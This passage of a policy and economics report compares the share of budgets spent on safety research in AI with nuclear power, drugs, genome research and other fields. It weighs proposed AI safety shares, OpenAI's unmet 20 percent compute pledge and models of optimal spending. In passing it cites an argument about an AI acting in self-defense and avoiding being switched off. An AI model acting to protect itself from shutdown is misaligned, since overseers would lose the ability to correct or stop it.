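| AI: company spending | — | Safety research and testing | Research and development costs | 2026 | — |
| AI: US, UK, Canadian and EU governments | — | Research on social effects | Public AI research budgets | 2025–26 | — |
| AI: US, UK, Canadian and EU governments | — | Research on the risks of AI systems | Public AI research budgets | 2025–26 | — |
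| AI: published research | About 2% | Papers on safety, broadly defined | AI papers worldwide | 2017–22 | Low as a measure of effort, and old |
| Human genome research | 5.3% | Research on social effects | The genome institute's budget for outside research | 2021 | High: published budgets |
| Biotech crops | At least 2% | Research on environmental risks | Agriculture Department's biotechnology research | Since 2002 | Low: a legal minimum, with no published total to check it |
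| Synthetic biology | About 1% | Research on social effects | Federal research funding for the field | 2008–14 | Low: a search for one phrase |
| Synthetic biology | 0.2% | Research on physical risks | Federal research funding for the field | 2008–14 | Low: a search for one phrase |
| Nuclear power | 37% | Research on reactor safety | Civilian research by three main sponsors | 1986 | Fair: budget records, without the manufacturers |
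| Nanotechnology | About 4% | Research on physical risks, after an audit | Federal nanotechnology research | 2010 | High: auditors examined individual projects |
| Nanotechnology | 2.4% | "Responsible development" | Federal nanotechnology research | 2024 | Fair: agencies sort their own projects |
| Drugs | 10–52% | Safety testing before approval | Cash cost of developing one successful drug | 2024 study | Low: depends on how one divides the cost of trials |
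| Aircraft | 2–9% | Testing and certification | Cost of developing a passenger airplane | Not stated | Low: a brief investigation |

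## Shares that researchers have proposed for AI

The smallest safety share proposed for AI is about 9 percent, from Schons in *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*. The largest is at least a third, from Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. On the forum LessWrong, ptd (2026) proposes 25 percent in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*. OpenAI pledged 20 percent in 2023, and Anthropic estimates that it gives safety about 6 percent of its research computing.

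| Who | Share | Of what | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | At least a third | AI research and development budgets | Rough parity with spending on capabilities |
| ptd | 25% | AI companies' computing | Safety's share of the cost of building nuclear plants |
| OpenAI | 20% | Computing it had secured by July 2023 | Nobody knew how to control a superintelligent AI |
| Schons | About 9% | Training and assurance costs combined | The stakes, and the practice of drug companies |

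All of these are expert judgments. Only ptd takes the number itself from another technology.

### A third of research budgets

Bengio and 24 co-authors call on major technology companies and public funders to spend a third of their "AI R&D budget" on safety. Under this rule, a company that spends $60 billion a year, including $9 billion on AI research and development, would spend $3 billion on safety. A third of its whole budget would be $20 billion.

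The only reason they give for the fraction is that it is "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". But if a third of the budget goes to safety and the rest to capabilities, capabilities get twice as much. The two are equal only if another third pays for something else, such as turning models into products. The sentence also cites a 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine learning safety, which helps show what researchers should study but not how much to spend.

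Bengio and colleagues draw on other safety-critical technologies only for their governance proposals, not for their proposed one-third share. They mention pharmaceuticals, finance and nuclear energy as fields where government oversight reduces risk. They take the safety case, a structured argument in which a developer shows that its system's risks are acceptable, from aviation, medical devices and defense software.

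"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" makes a stronger case for more safety and ethics research than for the share it proposes, at least a third of AI R&D budgets. It estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety, and it says that larger models will not automatically solve the open problems. It also acknowledges that technical work might not solve them in time. This is a good case for a large increase, but it would support a quarter or a half equally well.

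The proposed third would fund a broad range of work, including methods for controlling and understanding models, tests for dangerous abilities, ways to reduce bias, and defenses against cyberattacks and biological attacks that use AI. Anthropic's 6 percent may cover less than this, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large. A company that used 6 units of computing for safety and 94 for other research would have to increase safety to 47 units, almost eight times as much, to reach a third without cutting other research. If its total stayed at 100, it would have to cut other research by 29 percent.

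### Numbers from drugs and nuclear plants

Schons recommends a minimum ratio of "1:10 (training costs to assurance measures)". He must mean one dollar of assurance for every ten dollars of training, or about 9 percent of the two combined, because he says that his ratio falls short of both the one-third call and OpenAI's 20 percent. Read literally, the ratio means ten dollars of assurance for every dollar of training, or 91 percent. That would match the top of his range for drugs, where he writes the ratio of development to safety costs in the same order.

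On this reading, he asks AI companies for a small fraction of the 50 to 90 percent that he attributes to drug companies. He does not explain how he gets from the drug figure to the AI figure, and he adds that the right ratio for AI may be higher. The drug comparison supports his view that AI companies should spend more than they do now, but it does not support 9 percent in particular.

The 25 percent in ptd's post has a clearer derivation. According to ptd, safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30 percent of the capital cost of a nuclear plant, and 25 percent is the midpoint. The post also sets a deadline using the ECI, a scale on which Epoch AI rates the capabilities of models:

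1. The worst nuclear disaster, Chernobyl, did about $700 billion of damage.
2. The most damaging AI attack so far, on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in 2026, did about $3 billion to $6 billion of damage, when the strongest public model had a rating of 169.
3. Danger doubles with every five points on the scale.

Chernobyl was therefore 117 to 233 times as costly, or about seven or eight doublings. At five points per doubling, AI would become as dangerous as Chernobyl at a rating between 203 and 208, close to ptd's deadline of 205.

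The result depends mostly on the third assumption, which ptd calls heavily simplified and inaccurate. The 25 percent figure for the nuclear industry is also a problem, because it includes the cost of equipment such as containment buildings. A comparison limited to research would start from the 37 percent for nuclear research in 1986.

Larsen and Dean instead propose limiting research on capabilities. In their example of a slowdown, it falls to 20 percent of a company's computing, and service to customers takes 51 percent. That leaves 29 percent for everything else, but the limit does not by itself ensure that any of this goes to safety. Gan (2026) reports in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed minimum shares for both customers and safety research.

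### What became of OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It disbanded the team in May 2024.

For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) interviewed about six people who knew the team's work. All of them said the team never received anything close to 20 percent. Its share of the company's quarterly computing budget was much smaller, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. The team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but their account is credible because Jan Leike,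 who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly that it was sometimes "struggling for compute".

Nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. One source said it could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or very little until the final year. The pledge also covered only the computing that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so its value relative to the whole company would shrink as OpenAI acquired more chips. Suppose a company starts with 100 units of computing and doubles its supply every year:

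| Year | Company's computing | Safety's share at 20 units a year | Safety's share at 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 units | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 200 units | 10% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 400 units | 5% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 800 units | 2.5% | 0.6% |

Even on the generous reading, a company that kept its promise would be using 2.5 percent of its computing for safety by the fourth year. The genome institute's set-aside, by contrast, grows with the institute's budget.

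The numerator was unclear too. OpenAI later denied ever committing the computing to the Superalignment team and described the pledge as one to AI safety, which would let it count safety work by other teams toward the 20 percent. With no agreed definition of safety work, no yearly amount and no auditor, outsiders could not prove that the company had broken the pledge. The episode is good evidence against relying on voluntary shares, but it does not show whether 20 percent was the right amount.

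### An ethics program for AI

Several writers want AI to have its own version of the Human Genome Project's ethics program. Allen (2019), in *There's a reason we don't know much about AI*, calls the program a good precedent, though he dates its 5 percent share to 1990, when the NIH's share was still 3 percent. Isaac Kohane, a department head at Harvard Medical School, told him the money was "a symbol" of how seriously the NIH took ethics and a warning to geneticists to police themselves. The exact percentage matters little if the purpose is to send a signal.

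Others would model an AI project on the genome project as a whole. Real World Data Science's *An AI for humanity* (2023) proposes a publicly funded AI project and cites the genome project's ethics program when discussing the moral questions the AI project would raise. Lilian Coral makes a similar proposal in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. She cites the genome project's 5 percent but does not set a share for AI. She describes the rule both as a requirement of 5 percent and as "up to 5 percent", but the law makes 5 percent a minimum. Coral also wants a single government department to hold the AI budget, which would avoid the nanotechnology initiative's problem of having no central budget.

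The sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, proposed an ethics program for AI in *Science* in 2025. Making Science Public's *Participation at the core* (2025) lists her principles as ethics research integrated with the technical work, sustained funding, community engagement and rigorous evidence. In *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (Nelson and Green, 2026), she says she mainly wants people to discuss harms before they happen. Her example is the Chinese researcher who edited human genes, whom scientists around the world condemned almost immediately. She credits that response to years of earlier debate. By contrast, people still argue about who or what was at fault in a young person's suicide that may have involved a chatbot.

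Nelson concedes that the earlier debate did not stop the gene editing. The debate gave scientists a shared standard for judging the editing, which is useful but much less so than preventing it.

The genome program also had an advantage that AI lacks. The same government paid for the sequencing and the ethics research, so its staff could ask scientists to change their methods. Private companies control most advanced AI, which Making Science Public lists as an obstacle, along with the speed of development and the difficulty of explaining to the public the mathematics in which engineers make important choices. A legislature could give 5 percent of its AI research budget to ethics scholars, but that would not get them into the meetings where companies design their models.

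### Stanford's review of each grant

Stanford University has tried making ethical reflection a condition of every grant, with no money reserved for ethics research. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, describe how it works:

1. Researchers who apply to the university's AI institute submit a statement, at least a page long, on the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them.
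2. The institute chooses the projects it would like to fund on their merits.
3. Two or more professors from a panel read each of these proposals. One knows the general field and another brings a different perspective, such as philosophy or sociology.
4. The panel clears the project or asks the researchers to respond to its concerns, sometimes more than once.
5. The panel makes a recommendation, and the institute makes the final decision and releases the money.

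In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for responses from all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41. One large project was developing AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools might use them to replace teachers, and the researchers committed to designing a system that assumes a teacher is in the room.

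In 80 percent of the projects it sent back, the panel also found risks that the researchers had not mentioned, according to Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI's Negative Impact* (2021). This is probably the best evidence that the review added something, although the panel was judging its own contribution.

The evidence that the review changed research is weaker. Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 small projects and heard from 23. Of those who answered, 58 percent said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. A later version of the study, *Ethics and society review* (2022), gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 37 to 77 percent for the 58 percent figure. If the review influenced none of the 12 projects whose leaders did not reply, the share influenced would be about 38 percent. The people who designed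 the review also evaluated it, and they had no measure of how researchers had behaved before. A few participants had applied because they liked the idea of the review.

The panel supported every project, perhaps because the researchers fixed the problems or perhaps because the panel was reluctant to reject colleagues' work. The published examples suggest some real changes, though most were promises. The panel planned to check progress through grant holders' annual reports.

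The review has a clear advantage over a set-aside because every scientist who gets a grant has to take part. Scientists can ignore the ethics research that a set-aside pays other people to do. But a review cannot replace research. If a panel tells a team to test its model for bias and no good test exists, someone has to fund the work of developing one.

Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could attach a similar condition to resources they allocate internally, such as new staff positions. Computing would be an obvious candidate, with a team getting the chips for a large training run only after reviewers accepted its plan for reducing the risks.

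### Fixed shares or duties

The measures the White House has announced under its 2026 accord with AI companies set duties rather than percentages. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the September agreement as voluntary commitments to safety practices. In December, Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. A team of five people would satisfy the duty to form a safety team, unless the minimum standards due in January 2027 require more.

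Rules tied to AI capabilities can adapt to events more easily than a fixed spending share can. Besides calling for a third of budgets to go to safety, Bengio and colleagues want governments to adopt rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress is slow. The safety cases they propose would require companies to meet a standard of proof, as drug approval does, instead of a spending target. A company could spend the required third on safety and still release a dangerous model.

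Fixed shares also encourage relabeling, which the nanotechnology audits found even without a legal minimum. The usual response is to audit the shares. Larsen and Dean argue that simple logs of computing would be too easy to manipulate, but further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all computing, the error would be tolerable for checking a 20 percent limit on capabilities research, but as large as the entire share of research computing that Anthropic reports for safety. Companies can also comply only on paper. Bernstein and colleagues cite research on business regulation that found compliance offices sometimes exist just for appearances.

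Another complaint is that fixed shares waste money. If engineers made the monitoring that Constantin describes at OpenAI cheaper, a fixed share would still oblige the company to spend the savings on something else that counted as safety. This argument is strong for safeguards that already exist but weaker for unsolved problems, where nobody can specify what companies should be required to do. Bengio and colleagues point out that current tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out. Companies therefore could not yet comply with a law requiring them to prove that a model lacks such abilities, and a reserved share is one way to pay for better tests. Gan's economic model also suggests that committing to a constant share early costs little, unless the safety work also makes AI more capable.

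Skeptics also doubt that there are enough good safety researchers to use the money. An eightfold increase in a year would bring in weak projects. But the share could rise in steps, as ptd proposes, or the requirement could include an exception, like the one in the genome law, for years with too few eligible proposals. The shortage may also be less serious because some safety research needs computing more than people. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 members when it closed, and their colleagues said they lacked chips.

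A fixed share of the budget does little to make researchers independent of whoever controls that budget. Dolan and colleagues ask whether science policy can serve the public when the genome institute funds it from its own budget, and the problem is worse in a company that can disband its safety team without asking anyone. Outside auditors and mandatory reports protect against that better than a higher percentage does. A fixed share makes more sense for public research budgets, where a legislature can define the total from which the share is calculated and anyone can check the published accounts.

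## What economic models say about the right share

Economists' rule for preventing harm is to keep spending until one more dollar prevents only one dollar of expected loss. For a technology program, this rule determines the best share of the budget to spend on safety and when two programs should spend the same share.

### The rule

Suppose a program spends *s* on safety, and *p*(*s*) is the probability of a loss *L* after it has spent that much. The people in charge should make the sum of safety spending and expected loss as small as possible:

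*s* + *p*(*s*) × *L*.

Safety spending should increase as long as one more dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected loss. It should stop increasing where −*p*′(*s*) × *L* = 1. Here *L* is the loss, and *p*′(*s*) is the change in its probability from one more dollar, which is negative because spending lowers the risk.

Let *e* be the percentage fall in risk from one percent more spending, so that *e* = −*p*′(*s*) × *s* ÷ *p*(*s*). Multiplying both sides of the stopping condition by *s* gives

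*s* = *e* × *p*(*s*) × *L*.

Dividing by the program's total spending gives the best safety share. If total spending is $100 billion, the remaining expected loss is $10 billion and *e* is 0.5, the program should spend $5 billion on safety, or 5 percent. The share changes with each input:

| Change to the example | Best safety share |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Remaining expected loss of $20 billion | 10% |
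| *e* of 0.1 | 1% |
| Total spending of $200 billion | 2.5% |
| Half the probability and twice the loss | 5% |

The remaining expected loss in the formula is the loss left after the program has spent the best amount, so using today's risk instead can give the wrong answer. Suppose *e* is 0.5 at every level of spending, and the program now spends only $1.25 billion, with a remaining expected loss of $20 billion. The formula then gives $10 billion, which is too much. The program should spend more than it does now, since another dollar would prevent $8 of loss, but the risk falls as spending rises, and the best amount is still $5 billion.

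A share borrowed from another program is right for AI only if *e* multiplied by the remaining expected loss per dollar of total spending is the same for both programs. Suppose gene mapping has a remaining expected loss of 10 cents per dollar and an *e* of 0.5, while AI has a remaining expected loss of $2 per dollar and an *e* of 0.025. The best share is then 5 percent for both, but only by coincidence. If *e* for AI were 0.1, its best share would be 20 percent.

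For the comparison to be useful, the benchmark program must also have spent the right amount on safety and ethics research. There is little reason to assume the Human Genome Project did, since its ethics share began as a promise at a press conference.

### Jones's estimate for AI

The Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates these quantities for AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He imagines a typical American who divides income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. After about ten years, AI either kills everyone or the danger is over. The person values only their own remaining life, and AI development goes ahead whatever they decide.

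If *s* is now the fraction of income that goes to reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = *e* × remaining risk × value of life.

This is the simple rule with income as the total. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, which is around 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones considers 0.01 a plausible minimum for *e*. With a 1 percent risk, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8 percent.

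His full model also specifies how far money can lower the risk. In the baseline, unlimited spending could eliminate half of a 1 percent risk, and a full year's GDP would eliminate half of that half. The model then gives these results:

| Case | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% |
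| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| People also value a future generation as large as today's population | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. When he allowed risks of up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent.

In a third of the original runs, the best level of spending was zero. This happens when even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar's worth of expected loss, because the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. In the baseline, either lowering the risk from 1 to 0.1 percent or making the spending a fifth as effective reduces the best level of spending from 15.8 percent to zero.

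The baseline result looks too high given the model's inputs. According to Jones's August 2025 slides, spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but a year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. The model seems to recommend the spending because it counts ten years of payments toward the reduction in risk but only one year as a cost. In the paper's introduction, Jones instead divides the willingness to pay over the whole period.

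If all ten years count as a cost, the best level of spending in the baseline is zero, and it rises above zero only when the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. The best level is 8.3 percent of GDP for a 5 percent risk and 15.8 percent for a 10 percent risk. The quick estimate falls from 1.8 percent to about 0.2 percent, and spending nothing is best in more of the simulations.

Jones's case for very large spending therefore depends on assuming a risk above his cautious 1 percent. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

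### A share of GDP is not a share of AI research

One percent of GDP is far more money than the 6 percent of research computing that Anthropic gives to safety. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1 percent of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, writes in a conference response, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, that all AI investment in the United States was about 1 percent of GDP. Spending Jones's 1 percent on safety would therefore have meant spending about as much on safety as the country invested in AI.

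Five percent of that investment would have been about $16 billion, or 0.05 percent of GDP. A third of it would have been about $100 billion, which Jones's slides describe as "straightforward to justify".

A share of GDP can also include lost output, which no research budget would list. Most of the 4 percent of GDP that Americans gave up during the Covid-19 pandemic was output lost because people stayed home. In his slides, Jones suggests slowing AI down, or concentrating on narrow uses such as medical research, as possible ways to reduce the risk. A delay that cost the country $200 billion in output would amount to about 0.6 percent of GDP without adding anything to AI companies' safety budgets.

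Lashkari asks whether safety spending can be separated from slower development, since most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how fast AI advances. The economist Joshua Gans goes further in *i think we will be ok*, arguing that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically. Gans overlooks the testing and monitoring that companies already do, though nobody has shown how much those measures reduce the chance of extinction. If Gans is right, the main cost of safety is forgone output, and a share of research spending would leave out most of that cost.

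### Disputes about the inputs

Jones's critics mostly accept his method but question its inputs. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, asks whether societies value each life at $10 million when everyone might die at once. She looks at defense against asteroids, which could also destroy a city or end civilization. In 2022 NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it.

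Chevalier estimates that this work halved the risk of an asteroid devastating the United States, preventing a 0.0012 percent chance of disaster over ten years. With a generous total cost of $3 billion and a population of 340 million, the implied value of a life is

$3 billion ÷ (0.000012 × 340 million) ≈ $0.74 million.

She rounds this to $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now. With her value, optimal spending is zero even in Jones's original baseline.

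But Chevalier measured what governments pay, which may be less than they should. She accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk, and she suggests that people may find it hard to judge very small probabilities. In a 2023 survey, only 9 percent of Americans thought NASA should do no work on asteroid defense. Even her lower value of life could justify large spending on reducing AI risk, if the spending works. Halving a 1 percent risk of extinction would save an expected 1.7 million American lives, worth about $1.3 trillion at $0.75 million each, or $130 billion a year for ten years.

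Other critics dispute the probability of disaster. Lashkari notes that overconfidence and question wording can skew surveys of AI researchers, and quotes a former president of the main American AI society who thought the questions took the viewpoint of people worried about extinction. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that models like Jones's assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. Gans reasons that an AI would have no need to kill people as long as they found it too valuable to switch off. His argument covers only an AI acting in self-defense, not terrorists using AI to design a virus, which is one of Jones's two main scenarios.

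A rival model supports more spending. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that a government acting in everyone's interest would pay at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even if the risk is as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimates. The paper compares a future with the risk to one without it, so its 10 percent is the most that complete safety would be worth. Whether any amount of money could buy complete safety is a separate question. In terms of the simple rule, the paper estimates the expected loss but leaves out *e*.

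Gan does model the effect of spending, measured as a share of a company's computing. In the starting case, safety gets 5 percent of computing and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. Raising safety's share to about 15 percent by taking computing from customers lowers the probability to 58 percent. Safety computing nearly triples and the risk falls by 23 percent, so *e* is roughly 0.24. That is close to the value of about 0.2 in most of Jones's scenarios, but neither value was measured. Gan chose the effectiveness of safety research to match a forecast by the AI Futures Project, in which more careful development lowers the risk from 75 to 40 percent.

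The 15 percent is the most that safety can receive at a constant rate before customers lose more than a limit Gan sets in advance, so it is not the best share in the sense of the simple rule either. A looser limit would allow a larger share.

Uncertainty about *e* is the biggest obstacle to calculating the best share, and better estimates of the probability of disaster would not resolve it. For the same remaining expected loss, raising *e* from Jones's minimum of 0.01 to 0.2 multiplies the recommended spending by 20.

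### How AI differs from the benchmark programs

#### Size and reach of the harm

At a 1 percent risk, the expected loss is 3.4 million American lives, or $34 trillion at $10 million each. Spread over ten years, that is $3.4 trillion a year, or about $11 of expected harm for every dollar of the AI investment that Lashkari reports. The genome project's 5 percent would be the best share for a program with 10 cents of expected harm per dollar and an *e* of 0.5. With $11 of expected harm per dollar, AI's best share would be 11 percent even if *e* were only 0.01.

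For an extinction risk of 0.001 percent, the expected harm is about 1 cent per dollar, a tenth of the level in the genome example. The genome percentage would then be far too high for extinction risk alone, though AI can do other harm.

Harm from genetic information was also easier to correct later. If insurers used genetic tests unfairly, Congress could ban the practice, and the people affected would still be alive to benefit. Research done in advance is worth more when the damage can't be repaired.

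#### How well people understand the hazard

Reactor engineers could use LOFT to test their predictions about coolant loss, which helped them estimate how much a better cooling system would reduce the risk. AI researchers have no agreed sequence of events leading to a catastrophe, so they can only guess at *e*.

Poor understanding can justify either more or less spending. Suppose a $1 billion research program has a one-in-five chance of finding a method that would halve an expected loss of $20 billion. On average it would prevent $2 billion of loss, so it is worth funding even though it will probably fail. If the chance of success were one in twenty, it would not be worth funding. Lashkari points out that a government could also plan for the worst plausible probability, which usually favors spending more, or wait for more information about the danger.

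#### Who pays and who suffers

The simple rule assumes that whoever pays for safety bears the whole loss, but an AI company would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. If the company in the $100 billion example expected to pay for a tenth of the harm, it would stop adding to its safety spending when another dollar prevented $10 of harm. With *e* steady at 0.5, it would spend about 1.1 percent on safety instead of 5 percent.

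Competition can lower the share further. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn in which companies divide their resources between speed and safety, and each gives a smaller share to safety as more companies join the race. Companies may keep racing even when they expect advanced AI to do more harm than good, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt them anyway.

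Countries have a similar problem. Chevalier notes that people who stayed home during the pandemic protected themselves most, whereas asteroid defense protects everyone, including countries that pay nothing. The United States and Europe pay for nearly all of it. Another industry's safety share may therefore be low because its companies could leave others to bear the harm, in which case it would be too low a benchmark for AI. Drug companies, by contrast, are required by law to pay for trials before they can sell a drug. Jones suggests a tax on AI chips to fund safety research, which would make AI developers pay for some of the risk they create.

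#### Speed of growth

If a program's total spending doubles and its expected loss stays the same, the best safety share falls by half. The share should stay constant only if the expected loss grows as fast as the spending. That may be roughly true of a mature industry, but AI spending is growing very quickly, and the expected loss may grow faster or slower.

The best share also depends on timing, because safety knowledge gained early reduces all later risks. In Gan's model, a company does better by giving safety about 26 percent of its computing at first and returning to 5 percent when its AI is 30 percent of the way to the final level of capability. This lowers the probability of catastrophe to 52 percent, compared with 58 percent for a constant share that costs customers the same. In some other growth models, the best safety share rises over time, because richer people gain less from extra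 consumption and have more to lose by dying. Both results are reasons not to copy a percentage that stayed nearly fixed for decades.

#### Whether safety work improves the product

If safety work also makes a product easier to sell, so that half of every dollar spent on it comes back as revenue, each dollar of safety work costs a net 50 cents. With *e* still at 0.5, the best share in the $100 billion example then rises from 5 to about 7.9 percent. Ethics research on the genome brought in no revenue, so the best share for it would differ from the best share for AI even if the dangers were identical.

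The same overlap can add to the danger if safety work speeds up the development of more powerful AI. In Gan's simulations, committing early to a fixed share raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points without this overlap, but by up to 5.9 points with it. A regulator who had known about the overlap could have set a larger safety share for the same loss to customers.

### When a borrowed share is still useful

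The best argument for borrowing a share from another technology program is that people can compare two dangers without agreeing on the size of either. Chevalier writes that some experts put the risk of extinction from AI as low as the risk from an asteroid, while others put it above 10 percent. The simple rule gives these experts very different answers, and no calculation will settle their disagreement soon.

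People with different estimates of the risk from AI may still agree that it carries more expected harm per dollar than engineered crops do. If they also agree that the 2 percent rule for crop research is not excessive, and that safety research reduces risk at least as effectively for AI as for crops, then 2 percent is a reasonable minimum for AI. The comparison can also expose inconsistencies. An official who supports 2 percent for crops and 1 percent for AI should be able to say whether AI is less dangerous per dollar or its safety research is less effective.

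This estimate is only a rough minimum, and its weakest part is the assumption about effectiveness. It also depends on an honest choice of benchmark. A critic of AI companies can cite nuclear research at 37 percent or drug development at up to half, while a company can cite synthetic biology at 0.2 percent. Either could choose a benchmark after seeing the numbers and still give a plausible reason for it.

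People arguing about shares of GDP have the same freedom. The last column of this table assumes that spending should be proportional to risk, and asks what each precedent implies for a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years:

| Precedent | Share of US GDP | Equivalent for AI, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 precautions | 4%, for a 0.3% risk of death | 1.3%, or about $410 billion |
| Climate change | 0.6–1.2% a year | No single probability to scale from |
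| Asteroid defense | 0.001% a year | 0.4%, or about $125 billion |

The Covid figure is about 4,000 times the asteroid figure before the adjustment and about three times the asteroid figure after it. Much of the apparent inconsistency between these precedents comes from comparing spending on risks of very different sizes.

Advocates could avoid selective choice by picking their benchmarks before looking at the shares and reporting every program that meets their criteria. They should choose programs that do the same kind of safety work and measure its share against the same kind of total, and adjust for risk where an estimate exists. Adjusting for effectiveness is much harder. NASA could measure how far its spacecraft moved the asteroid, but AI researchers have no comparable test of how far their work lowers the risk of extinction.
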